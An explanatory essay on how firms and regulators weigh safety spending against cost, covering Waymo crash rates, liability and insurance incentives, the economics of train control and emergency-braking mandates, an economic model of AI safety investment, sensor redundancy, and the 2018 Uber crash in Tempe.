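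If the San Francisco and Arizona crashes were the only fatal ones in the 271.3 million miles, the best estimate is 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and the upper limit is about 2.3. Waymo could therefore be safer than human drivers or up to about twice as deadly. This comparison slightly overstates Waymo's relative risk, because a death in a collision between two human drivers counts once against the miles of both cars, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that one of its cars is in. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to draw a conclusion.

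The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The company calculated these figures itself, although it publishes the data behind them and journals have reviewed the method. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that injury crashes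 were 81 per cent lower, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

Waymo's comparison covers city streets but not freeways, and cannot adjust for the time of day. It also combines many versions of the software, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. A good long-run average could therefore hide a bad recent update for some time.

Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the Los Angeles Times found, but the company was also putting more cars on the road. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether the risk per mile went up or down.

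### How organisations drift

Most organisations don't have hundreds of millions of miles of data. They have to decide what to spend on safety after a few years without a serious incident, while paying for it every month.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error, tried to explain how safety margins shrink without anyone deciding to shrink them. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictures daily work as moving within three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and an accident can happen beyond the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by asking for lower costs, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push the work towards the third boundary.

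The model assumes that people have some freedom in how they work, and that they notice savings in money and effort more readily than a loss of safety. Having several safety layers makes the loss even harder to notice, because when one person skips a check, the other layers usually prevent an accident. The danger depends on what people elsewhere have skipped, which that person may not know. Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates, until an ordinary variation in somebody's work sets off an accident. One of his cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open.

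Many accident histories fit this pattern, but investigators study those organisations because they had an accident. Others may have made the same cuts to safety without harm, or noticed the danger and stopped. Rasmussen's model also does not specify how fast an organisation drifts or how close it is to the boundary, so a manager cannot use it to judge whether the next saving is safe.

In a 2001 article about manufacturers, Repenning and Sterman complained that nobody gets credit for preventing problems. The article helps explain why managers keep making cuts after the first one. In its model, output equals the hours people spend producing multiplied by their output per hour. Output per hour falls over time unless people also spend hours on maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects, and the benefits of that work take months to appear.

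Suppose, with invented figures, that a team spends 35 hours a week on production and five on prevention. If it switches all 40 to production, output rises by 14 per cent at once. If output per hour then falls by 2 per cent a month, total output drops below its original level after seven months. The manager now has more breakdowns and even less time for prevention, which Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. They also expect managers to blame the workers for the decline, because the cut to prevention that caused it happened months earlier.

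In Repenning and Sterman's model, managers can eventually notice the trap because the manufacturer's output falls. If the warehouse removed the forklift stop system, it would gain from having fewer false stops and would see no later decline unless there was an accident. Because such accidents are rare, its managers may never see a warning sign.

In *Dynamic Modeling of the Tradeoff Between Productivity and Safety in Critical Engineering Systems*, Cowing, Paté-Cornell and Glynn (2004) ask what a manager should do if the risks are known. They model a plant as moving between phases such as operation, shutdown and accident. The probability of each move depends on the plant's present state and on management's rules, such as how often to stop for maintenance. The model takes these probabilities from an engineering risk assessment and calculates how productive and how safe each set of rules would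 be in the long run. Their main example is a nuclear power plant, where one choice is when to shut down the reactor if part of the emergency cooling system is not working.

A simpler invented example shows how short-run and long-run results can differ. A plant gets ten warnings in each year of operation, and stopping to investigate one takes a day. On average, one ignored warning in 500 causes an accident that closes the plant for two years, and the rest have no effect. Over the long run, a plant that always stops loses about ten days of production a year, and a plant that never stops loses about 14. Yet the plant that never stops has a 90 per cent chance of running for its first five years without an accident, and until it has one, it produces more than the plant that always stops.

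A manager who knew the correct probabilities would choose to stop, but cannot learn them from the plant's own record. After five years with 50 ignored warnings and no accident, the chance of an accident per warning could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 6 per cent, which is 30 times the true figure. A manager who relied on experience could easily conclude that the warnings were false alarms.

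### Do people read a near miss as proof of safety?

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but, by chance, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people respond to such events. In one experiment, participants assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, ran into trouble and survived by luck, or failed. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

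In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might disable it. Those who were told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on than those who weren't told. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss makes the danger feel smaller. Feeling less danger is not the same as taking the near miss as proof of safety, but it also leads to riskier choices.

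Some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risk when a past event looked like a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when it looked like a disaster that almost happened. After the same storm, one householder might think the house stood up well, while another might think a falling tree nearly hit it. The hazards in these experiments were all imaginary, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a working plant.

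Surviving a danger can be a good reason to worry less about it if the risk seemed high. Suppose someone thinks the chance of losing the rover in a storm is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent. After three safe crossings, they should be about 85 per cent sure that the lower figure is right. But if the two possibilities are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, three safe crossings should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 51 per cent. Most accidents that threaten automated systems are similarly unlikely. A near miss is a reason to worry more, because it shows that the hazard is real and that some of the protection has failed.

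### Evidence that arrives sooner

Safety specialists reply that nobody has to wait for accidents. A firm can track leading indicators, which are events that happen more often than accidents and may warn of them, such as near misses, minor collisions and demands on a safety layer.

At the rates in the forklift example, a company with 20 such warehouses and no extra stop system would see people step into a forklift's path about 20 times a year. The forklifts' own equipment would fail in two of those cases, but because people usually jump clear, there would be one accident every five years. If equipment failures rose from two a year to ten, managers could notice within a year by tracking the failures, but it might take a decade to see the change in the accident log.

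Leading indicators predict severe accidents when they are earlier steps in the same sequence and the chance of one step leading to the next stays steady. According to the regulators' account of the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, the gauge on the tank that overflowed had stuck 14 times in under four months beforehand. A stuck gauge was the first step towards the overflow, so each failure was a warning of that accident.

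The prediction fails if the later steps change. Suppose the warehouses install shelving that leaves people no room to jump out of the way. Equipment failures stay at two a year, but accidents rise from one every five years to two a year. Removing the stop system would not change the number of people who step in front of forklifts either, so a firm has to test a layer to find out whether it works.

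Minor accidents may also have different causes from severe ones, and preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refining processes were safe.

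Waymo's figures show how much the link between minor and severe accidents can vary. Among human drivers in its comparison, about 5.7 per cent of injury crashes cause a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 or so injury crashes would have included around ten serious ones, but there were about three. One reason may be that Waymo has a different mix of crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's injury crashes of this type are 48 per cent below the human level, while those at intersections are 96 per cent below it.

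Judging Waymo by its minor collisions would have overstated the danger. The same measure could understate the danger of a fleet that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at high speed. The outcome of an event can also be a poor guide to how bad it might have been. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a lane. Four vehicles got round it safely. A fifth hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital. A count of serious injuries would omit this crash, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes it anyway because it happened on a freeway.

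A firm can avoid part of this problem by grading each event on what it could plausibly have caused. The firm also needs people to report events honestly. If managers earn a bonus for few near misses, the number of reports may fall while the danger stays the same.

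## Who pays for the accident

Even a firm that knew its warehouse's accident rate exactly might leave out the forklift stop system, because it counts only its own losses. Someone hit by a forklift may lose health and earnings, their family may lose income, and public services may pay for part of the treatment. In this invented example, an accident costs everyone affected $15 million in total, of which the firm bears $3 million.

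| | Firm's losses only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per accident | $3,000,000 | $15,000,000 |
| Avoided loss per year | $29,700 | $148,500 |
| Cost of the system per year | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Net value per year | −$40,300 | $78,500 |

Leaving out the device saves the firm $40,300 a year but adds $118,800 a year to other people's expected losses, so installing it is worthwhile only when those losses are counted. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. In principle, the people at risk could pay the firm $50,000 a year to install the device, and both sides would gain. But they would first have to know about the danger, find each other and agree on who pays what.

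### The value of a statistical life

The wider calculation requires a money value for deaths. Government economists use the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The department adjusts the figure for inflation and real incomes, and for 2012 it was $9.1 million.

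The U.S. Department of Transportation bases the value of preventing a death on what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and the reduction would prevent one death on average.

The figure is not what anyone would accept for certain death, and courts do not normally use it to set damages. Economists infer such values largely from the extra pay in riskier jobs, which assumes that workers know the risks and could work elsewhere. If they underestimate the danger or have little choice of job, the extra pay understates what safety is worth to them. Still, leaving deaths out of a calculation means valuing them at zero. If a forklift accident killed one person and did no other harm, the stop system would avoid about $141,000 a year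 in losses, roughly twice its cost.

### Negligence law

If victims can sue, the firm has a reason to count their losses. American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew was adjusting mooring lines in New York Harbor when a barge broke loose and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had gone ashore the day before.

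Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

He concluded that the barge owner should have kept an attendant on board during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss. He did not put numbers on any of the three terms.

A safety layer's cost is best compared with the expected loss it removes. The forklift system costs $70,000 a year and avoids $148,500 in expected losses, so a court with those figures could find the firm negligent for leaving it out. The firm would then owe the victims $12 million on top of its own $3 million loss. A firm that expected to be held liable would install the system.

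Negligence law works less well when victims cannot prove their case. They have to find out that a layer was missing and show that it would have prevented the accident, and much of the evidence may be in logs that the firm controls. Some victims never sue, and others settle for less than they lost. If victims recovered a quarter of their losses on average, an accident would cost the firm $6 million, and the stop system would save the firm $59,400 a year, which is less than the system costs. The firm would gain from buying it only if victims recovered more than about 34 per cent. In most of the United States, employees generally cannot sue their own employer for negligence over a workplace injury. They receive workers' compensation instead, which usually covers medical costs and part of their lost wages.

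### Firms too poor to pay

A firm with $5 million can't pay $15 million in damages, even if a court orders it to. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages it owes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed such cases in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

If the warehouse firm has $5 million in assets, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $15 million or $50 million. The stop system then saves it only $49,500 a year. The firm would need about $7.1 million in assets before it gained from buying the system. Shavell showed that such firms take too little care and also do too much of the risky activity, because other people bear part of its cost. A large company can create the same problem by running its forklifts through a subsidiary that owns very little.

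Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A cheaper stop system might cost $30,000 a year and prevent half of accidents. Without it, the firm expects to lose its entire $5 million once in 100 years, an average of $50,000 a year. With it, accidents happen once in 200 years.

Under strict liability, each accident still costs the firm the full $5 million, so the system saves it only $25,000 a year. Under negligence, a firm that has installed the system owes the victims nothing and loses only its own $3 million per accident, so it saves $35,000 a year, more than the system costs. For the original stop system, which prevents 99 per cent of accidents, the liability rule makes little difference.

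### Insurance

Insurance could turn the cost of a rare accident into a yearly premium. If a policy covered the whole $15 million, and the insurer cut the premium by the expected yearly loss the system prevents, the firm would save $148,500 a year by installing it.

But policies usually have a limit, and with a limit of $5 million, the fair reduction in premium is only $49,500. A firm with few assets also has little reason to buy more cover, because the extra premium would go toward compensation that the firm could not otherwise pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but the premium encourages care only if the insurer checks which safety layers the firm has and charges accordingly. If the premium is flat, an insured firm may have less reason to buy the stop system than an uninsured one.

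Insurers also need data before they can offer a discount. In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes if the driver fails to react to an imminent collision. Jack Salzwedel, chairman of the insurers' research body IIHS and head of American Family Insurance, said wide deployment would help insurers measure the effect on losses, so more of them could explore discounts. The first buyers of a new safety layer may therefore save little on insurance. Insurers can gather data quickly on car crashes because they are common, but not on accidents that happen once a century at each site.

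### Direct mandates

A regulator can require the safety layer. A mandate applies even to firms that are poor, uninsured or unlikely to be sued, but the regulator has to know which layers are worth having, and a single rule usually covers sites with different risks. If an accident causes a $15 million loss, the forklift system is worth its cost only where demands come more often than about once in 212 years. A rule for every warehouse would also make those with less frequent demands buy it.

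Mandates can also take many years. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to issue 22 rules. By 2022, it had issued six, all after their legal deadlines, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*. The agency's staff has fallen 30 per cent from its 2024 peak.

Land Line, the magazine of a truckers' association that opposes mandatory automatic braking on heavy trucks, argues that delay is sometimes useful. A device that brakes for no reason can cause a crash, particularly in an 80,000-pound truck. Land Line reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 into false braking on some Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints, and has not closed it. So few complaints do not show that automatic braking does more harm than good, but a regulator should count false stops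 before requiring it.

### The British rule of gross disproportion

British law leaves the choice of safety layers largely to employers but requires them to give more weight to safety than to the burden of providing it. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer could leave out a measure only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

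A measure fails a plain cost-benefit test if it costs more than it saves. Under the British rule, an employer may still have to buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The next table applies both tests to the forklift system with a loss of $15 million. Here, a cost counts as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit.

| Demands | Avoided loss per year | Cost as a multiple of avoided loss | Plain cost-benefit analysis | Gross disproportion, factor of 3 |
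|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | $148,500 | 0.5 | Install | Install |
| One in 300 years | $49,500 | 1.4 | Leave out | Install |
| One in 1,000 years | $14,850 | 4.7 | Leave out | Leave out |

The law does not specify a factor. In evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

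British law differs from an ordinary business case in other ways too. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that a further measure was not reasonably practicable. Under HSE's guidance, it cannot plead that it could not afford one. Because the comparison concerns the risk to people, the warehouse could not use its own $3 million as the value of the benefit.

One argument for tilting the calculation in favour of safety is that the firm that would pay for the measure usually makes the estimates, and those estimates are often poor. The tilt guards against the firm's mistakes and self-interest. The argument against it is that the same money might save more people elsewhere. With a factor of 3 and a value of $14.2 million per life, a firm could have to spend up to $42.6 million to prevent one death. If other measures could prevent a death for $14.2 million each, the same money would prevent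 three deaths.

### Positive train control

In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been texting. The following month, Congress required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic cargoes. The system tracks a train's position and speed. It brakes automatically if the train is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone without permission or run through a wrongly set switch.

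The Federal Railroad Administration, the regulator that had to write the detailed rule, published its estimates in 2010. They cover 20 years.

| Discount rate | Cost | Safety benefits | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | $13.2 billion | $674 million | about $20 |
| 7 per cent | about $9.5 billion | $440 million | about $22 |

The estimated safety benefits are low even though they include losses avoided by passengers and the public as well as by the railways. The agency left out possible business benefits, such as more efficient train services, because it was too unsure whether and when they would arrive. The cost is more than ten times the safety benefits, so a regulator using the factor of 10 that HSE suggested for high risks could call it grossly disproportionate.

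The agency went ahead because the law required it to. Congress had acted within weeks of a disaster, after accident investigators had recommended the technology for years. Legislators may also give extra weight to accidents that kill many passengers at once, since passengers can do nothing to protect themselves. That could be a reason to spend more than the calculation supports, but someone has to pay for it, and errors in the estimates alone can't easily explain a factor of 20.

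The threat of lawsuits would not have led the railways to pay for a system like this. At the time of the Chatsworth crash, federal law limited the total that all passengers in one accident could recover to $200 million, and the operators paid that amount.

Congress later moved the deadline to 2018, with extensions to 2020. In May 2015, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and derailed, killing eight people. Positive train control would have slowed the train, but it was not yet working on that stretch of track. At today's value of a statistical life, eight deaths come to about $114 million, or just over 1 per cent of the lower cost estimate. Injuries and damage would raise the total, but the system would still have to prevent many such accidents for its benefits to match its cost.

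### Automatic emergency braking

The official estimates for automatic emergency braking are almost the reverse. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires the system on new cars and light trucks and sets tests it must pass. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, reports NHTSA's cost estimate of $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or around $23 per vehicle. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year.

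That works out at less than $1 million for each death prevented, even without counting the injuries prevented. At the Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million per life, preventing the deaths alone is worth about $4.2 billion before discounting, or about 12 times the cost. NHTSA estimated net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetime, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. On these figures, each dollar spent brings about $17 to $22 in benefits.

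NHTSA reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that about 90 per cent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of automatic braking, largely because of carmakers' 2016 promise. But the promise covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 miles an hour. Only about 65 per cent of new vehicles passed the more demanding tests in the government's safety-rating programme.

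Pedestrians have even less influence over what carmakers install. The buyer pays for pedestrian braking, but pedestrians get most of the benefit. NHTSA doubted that carmakers would adopt it as readily as features that protect the people inside. It therefore required systems to detect pedestrians in the dark, when 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur.

The standard also requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour. In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency made only small changes that November, and in January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

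On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates call the extension unnecessary. Land Line reports that NHTSA also fears manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would make them illegal to sell.

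Carmakers dispute both the standard's feasibility and its benefits. The Alliance told the court that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology, and its president says that cars built to meet it would brake unpredictably. But when NHTSA wrote the rule, it found that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid collisions in tests at speeds above those in its existing procedures. *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*, from Consumer Reports, which campaigned for the standard, says that performance varies widely between models and that NHTSA has already shown that meeting the standard is feasible. Both sides may be partly right, because a standard that some cars can nearly meet may still require expensive changes to many others.

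NHTSA's figures give a rough idea of how large those expenses would have to be. At $23 per vehicle, $354 million covers about 15 million vehicles, so the benefits come to between $400 and $500 per vehicle. The real cost per vehicle would have to exceed that to outweigh the benefits, unless false braking or poor performance also reduced them. A two-year delay would forgo net benefits of roughly $12 billion to $15 billion if it postponed the improvements in every new vehicle. The actual loss is probably smaller, because some carmakers will improve their systems anyway and others might have missed the original deadline.

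### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

Firms that use AI often build their products on another company's model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business, while the company that trained the model loses nothing directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out mathematically how much each company would spend on preventing such errors.

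The model has one provider and at least two competing firms that use its AI system. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm next decides whether to add training of its own and how much to sell. Its cost per unit of output, before the fee, is:

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much accidents from imperfect training add to it. The firm collects k training examples and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, gives the provider's examples less weight because they fit the firm's task less closely, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as training grows.

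A firm with a safer model has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It ignores the profit those rivals lose. Tsoy finds that competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, with five firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas give 53 per cent more safety training than the level that maximises industry profit.

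Firms can do more training than is most profitable and still do less than is best for society. In the same example, the firms do about 3 per cent less training than would maximise market welfare, the sum of consumers' gains from the products and the industry's profits. If there were more than seven such firms, they would do more training than that optimum. Extra competition does not always improve safety, because it also leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training.

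The provider's incentive is different because its training benefits every firm, but it gains only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the value with the firms. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and firms would do some training of their own in any case. The provider then does about a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. The firms together would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately, so no one arranges it.

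In this example, the firms make up the shortfall and the finished products are just as safe, but money is wasted because each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Safety suffers only if the best plan for the industry would have the provider do more than the firms would add on their own.

In the model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers total safety investment, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market or stop firms using AI. Fines and subsidies can also raise investment. These results assume perfect enforcement, which audit laws for AI developers may not achieve.

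Tsoy's results are theoretical and use no data on what companies spend. They cover frequent, limited errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and exclude catastrophes. The model assumes that firms are alike and that accidents cost them money through fines or lost reputation. Its main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. A firm would have less reason to invest in safety than the model implies if its customers never discovered that a chatbot had misled them, or if, as Shavell described, it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

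## Automatic stops: redundant sensors, emergency braking and interlocks

An automatic stop may miss a real danger or halt the machine when there is none. Engineers can usually reduce misses by making a sensor more sensitive, but this causes more false stops. Several sensors together can do better than one, depending on how many must detect a danger before the machine stops.

Suppose each sensor on a driverless forklift misses 1 per cent of the people in the forklift's path and identifies 5 per cent of harmless objects as people. These figures are invented. Suppose also, for now, that the sensors make errors independently.

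| The forklift stops when | Engineers' shorthand | Dangers missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only sensor detects a person | 1oo1 | 1% | 5% |
| either of two sensors does | 1oo2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| both of two sensors do | 2oo2 | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| at least two of three sensors do | 2oo3 | about 0.03% | about 0.7% |

If either sensor can stop the forklift, the system fails only when both miss the same person, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But either can also cause a false stop, so false stops nearly double. If both must detect a person before the forklift stops, false stops almost disappear, but the forklift drives on whenever one sensor misses somebody. Requiring detection by two of three sensors beats a single sensor on both measures, because one sensor's error can't cause or prevent a stop by itself.

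The stop system priced earlier in the forklift example had 500 false stops a year at $60 each and faced one demand in 100 years. One of these sensors would produce the same number of false stops if the forklifts passed 10,000 harmless objects a year. Adding a second sensor and stopping when either one triggers would avoid another $300 a year in accident losses, at $3 million per accident, but the extra false stops would cost $28,500 a year. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, false stops would fall to about 73 a year. That would save about $25,700 a year compared with one sensor and avoid nearly as much accident loss as the two-sensor system, so a manager could justify the extra sensors just to keep the forklifts moving.

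Staff in the single-sensor warehouse would see about 50,000 false stops for every real one. They could reasonably conclude that the system is a nuisance, even though it catches 99 of every 100 dangers.

### Failures that sensors share

The sensors on one machine usually share a power supply, the weather and a computer. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's misses comes from something that blinds all the sensors at once, such as dust. The 61508 Association assumed the same share for faults in its pair of shut-off valves. Engineers call this share β. If q is the chance that one sensor misses a danger, the chance that both of two sensors miss it is roughly:

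βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent, and the second is 0.008 per cent. The pair therefore misses about 0.11 per cent of dangers, 11 times as many as in the table. More sensors of the same kind would shrink only the second term, so the system would still miss at least one danger in 1,000 however many the firm bought. The two-of-three rule would miss about 0.12 per cent.

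Extra sensors can also reduce false stops only so far. If one in ten false stops comes from something that triggers every sensor, such as a cloud of steam, requiring two sensors to agree gives a false-stop rate of about 0.7 per cent instead of 0.25, and requiring more to agree would not bring it below 0.5 per cent.

Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together, because the conditions that blind a camera may not blind a radar. If that reduced β, the share of failures common to both sensors, from 10 per cent to 2, a pair would miss about 0.03 per cent of dangers. But if all the sensors feed one program, an error in that program can defeat all of them.

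### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures on the trip. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

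As sold, the XC90 had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. These worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to rank commands from two systems.

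Uber's own system restricted hard braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or if the braking would have to build up too suddenly. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she got no alert that it had begun. Afterwards, the car braked if it could still avoid the crash within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften a collision.

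Uber said it added the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This worry was plausible, since its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether unexpected braking caused any of these.

The car's records give this timeline:

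| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman; the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detected an unknown object; the software predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object, and the predicted path between standing still and moving along the next lane |
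| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer; the one-second suppression began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
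| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The car had redundant sensors, but they all fed the same software. Volvo's system could have braked independently of it.

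A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without Uber's limits on braking, the car would have either stopped in time or hit the pedestrian at a far lower speed. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests there showed that it could brake at 0.92 times the force of gravity, enough to stop it in just under 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it might still have hit her. Removing only the one-second wait would probably have helped much less, because avoiding her already took harder braking than Uber's other limits allowed. The system would have sounded its alarm a second earlier but still slowed the car only gradually.

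Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

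#### The operator and the missing colleague

With Volvo's braking off and Uber's held back, the driver was the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to avoid her.

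Uber had removed the second operator about five months before the crash because it wanted to run more test cars and a tablet had simplified note-taking. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could also spot a hazard and remind the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, though she was not using it just before the crash.

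The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving. If a second person had looked away just as often, at unrelated moments, both would have been looking away about 12 per cent of the time. A colleague taking notes on a laptop might have looked down more often than the operator did, but would probably also have objected to the operator watching a television show.

Uber could also have caught the problem on video. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

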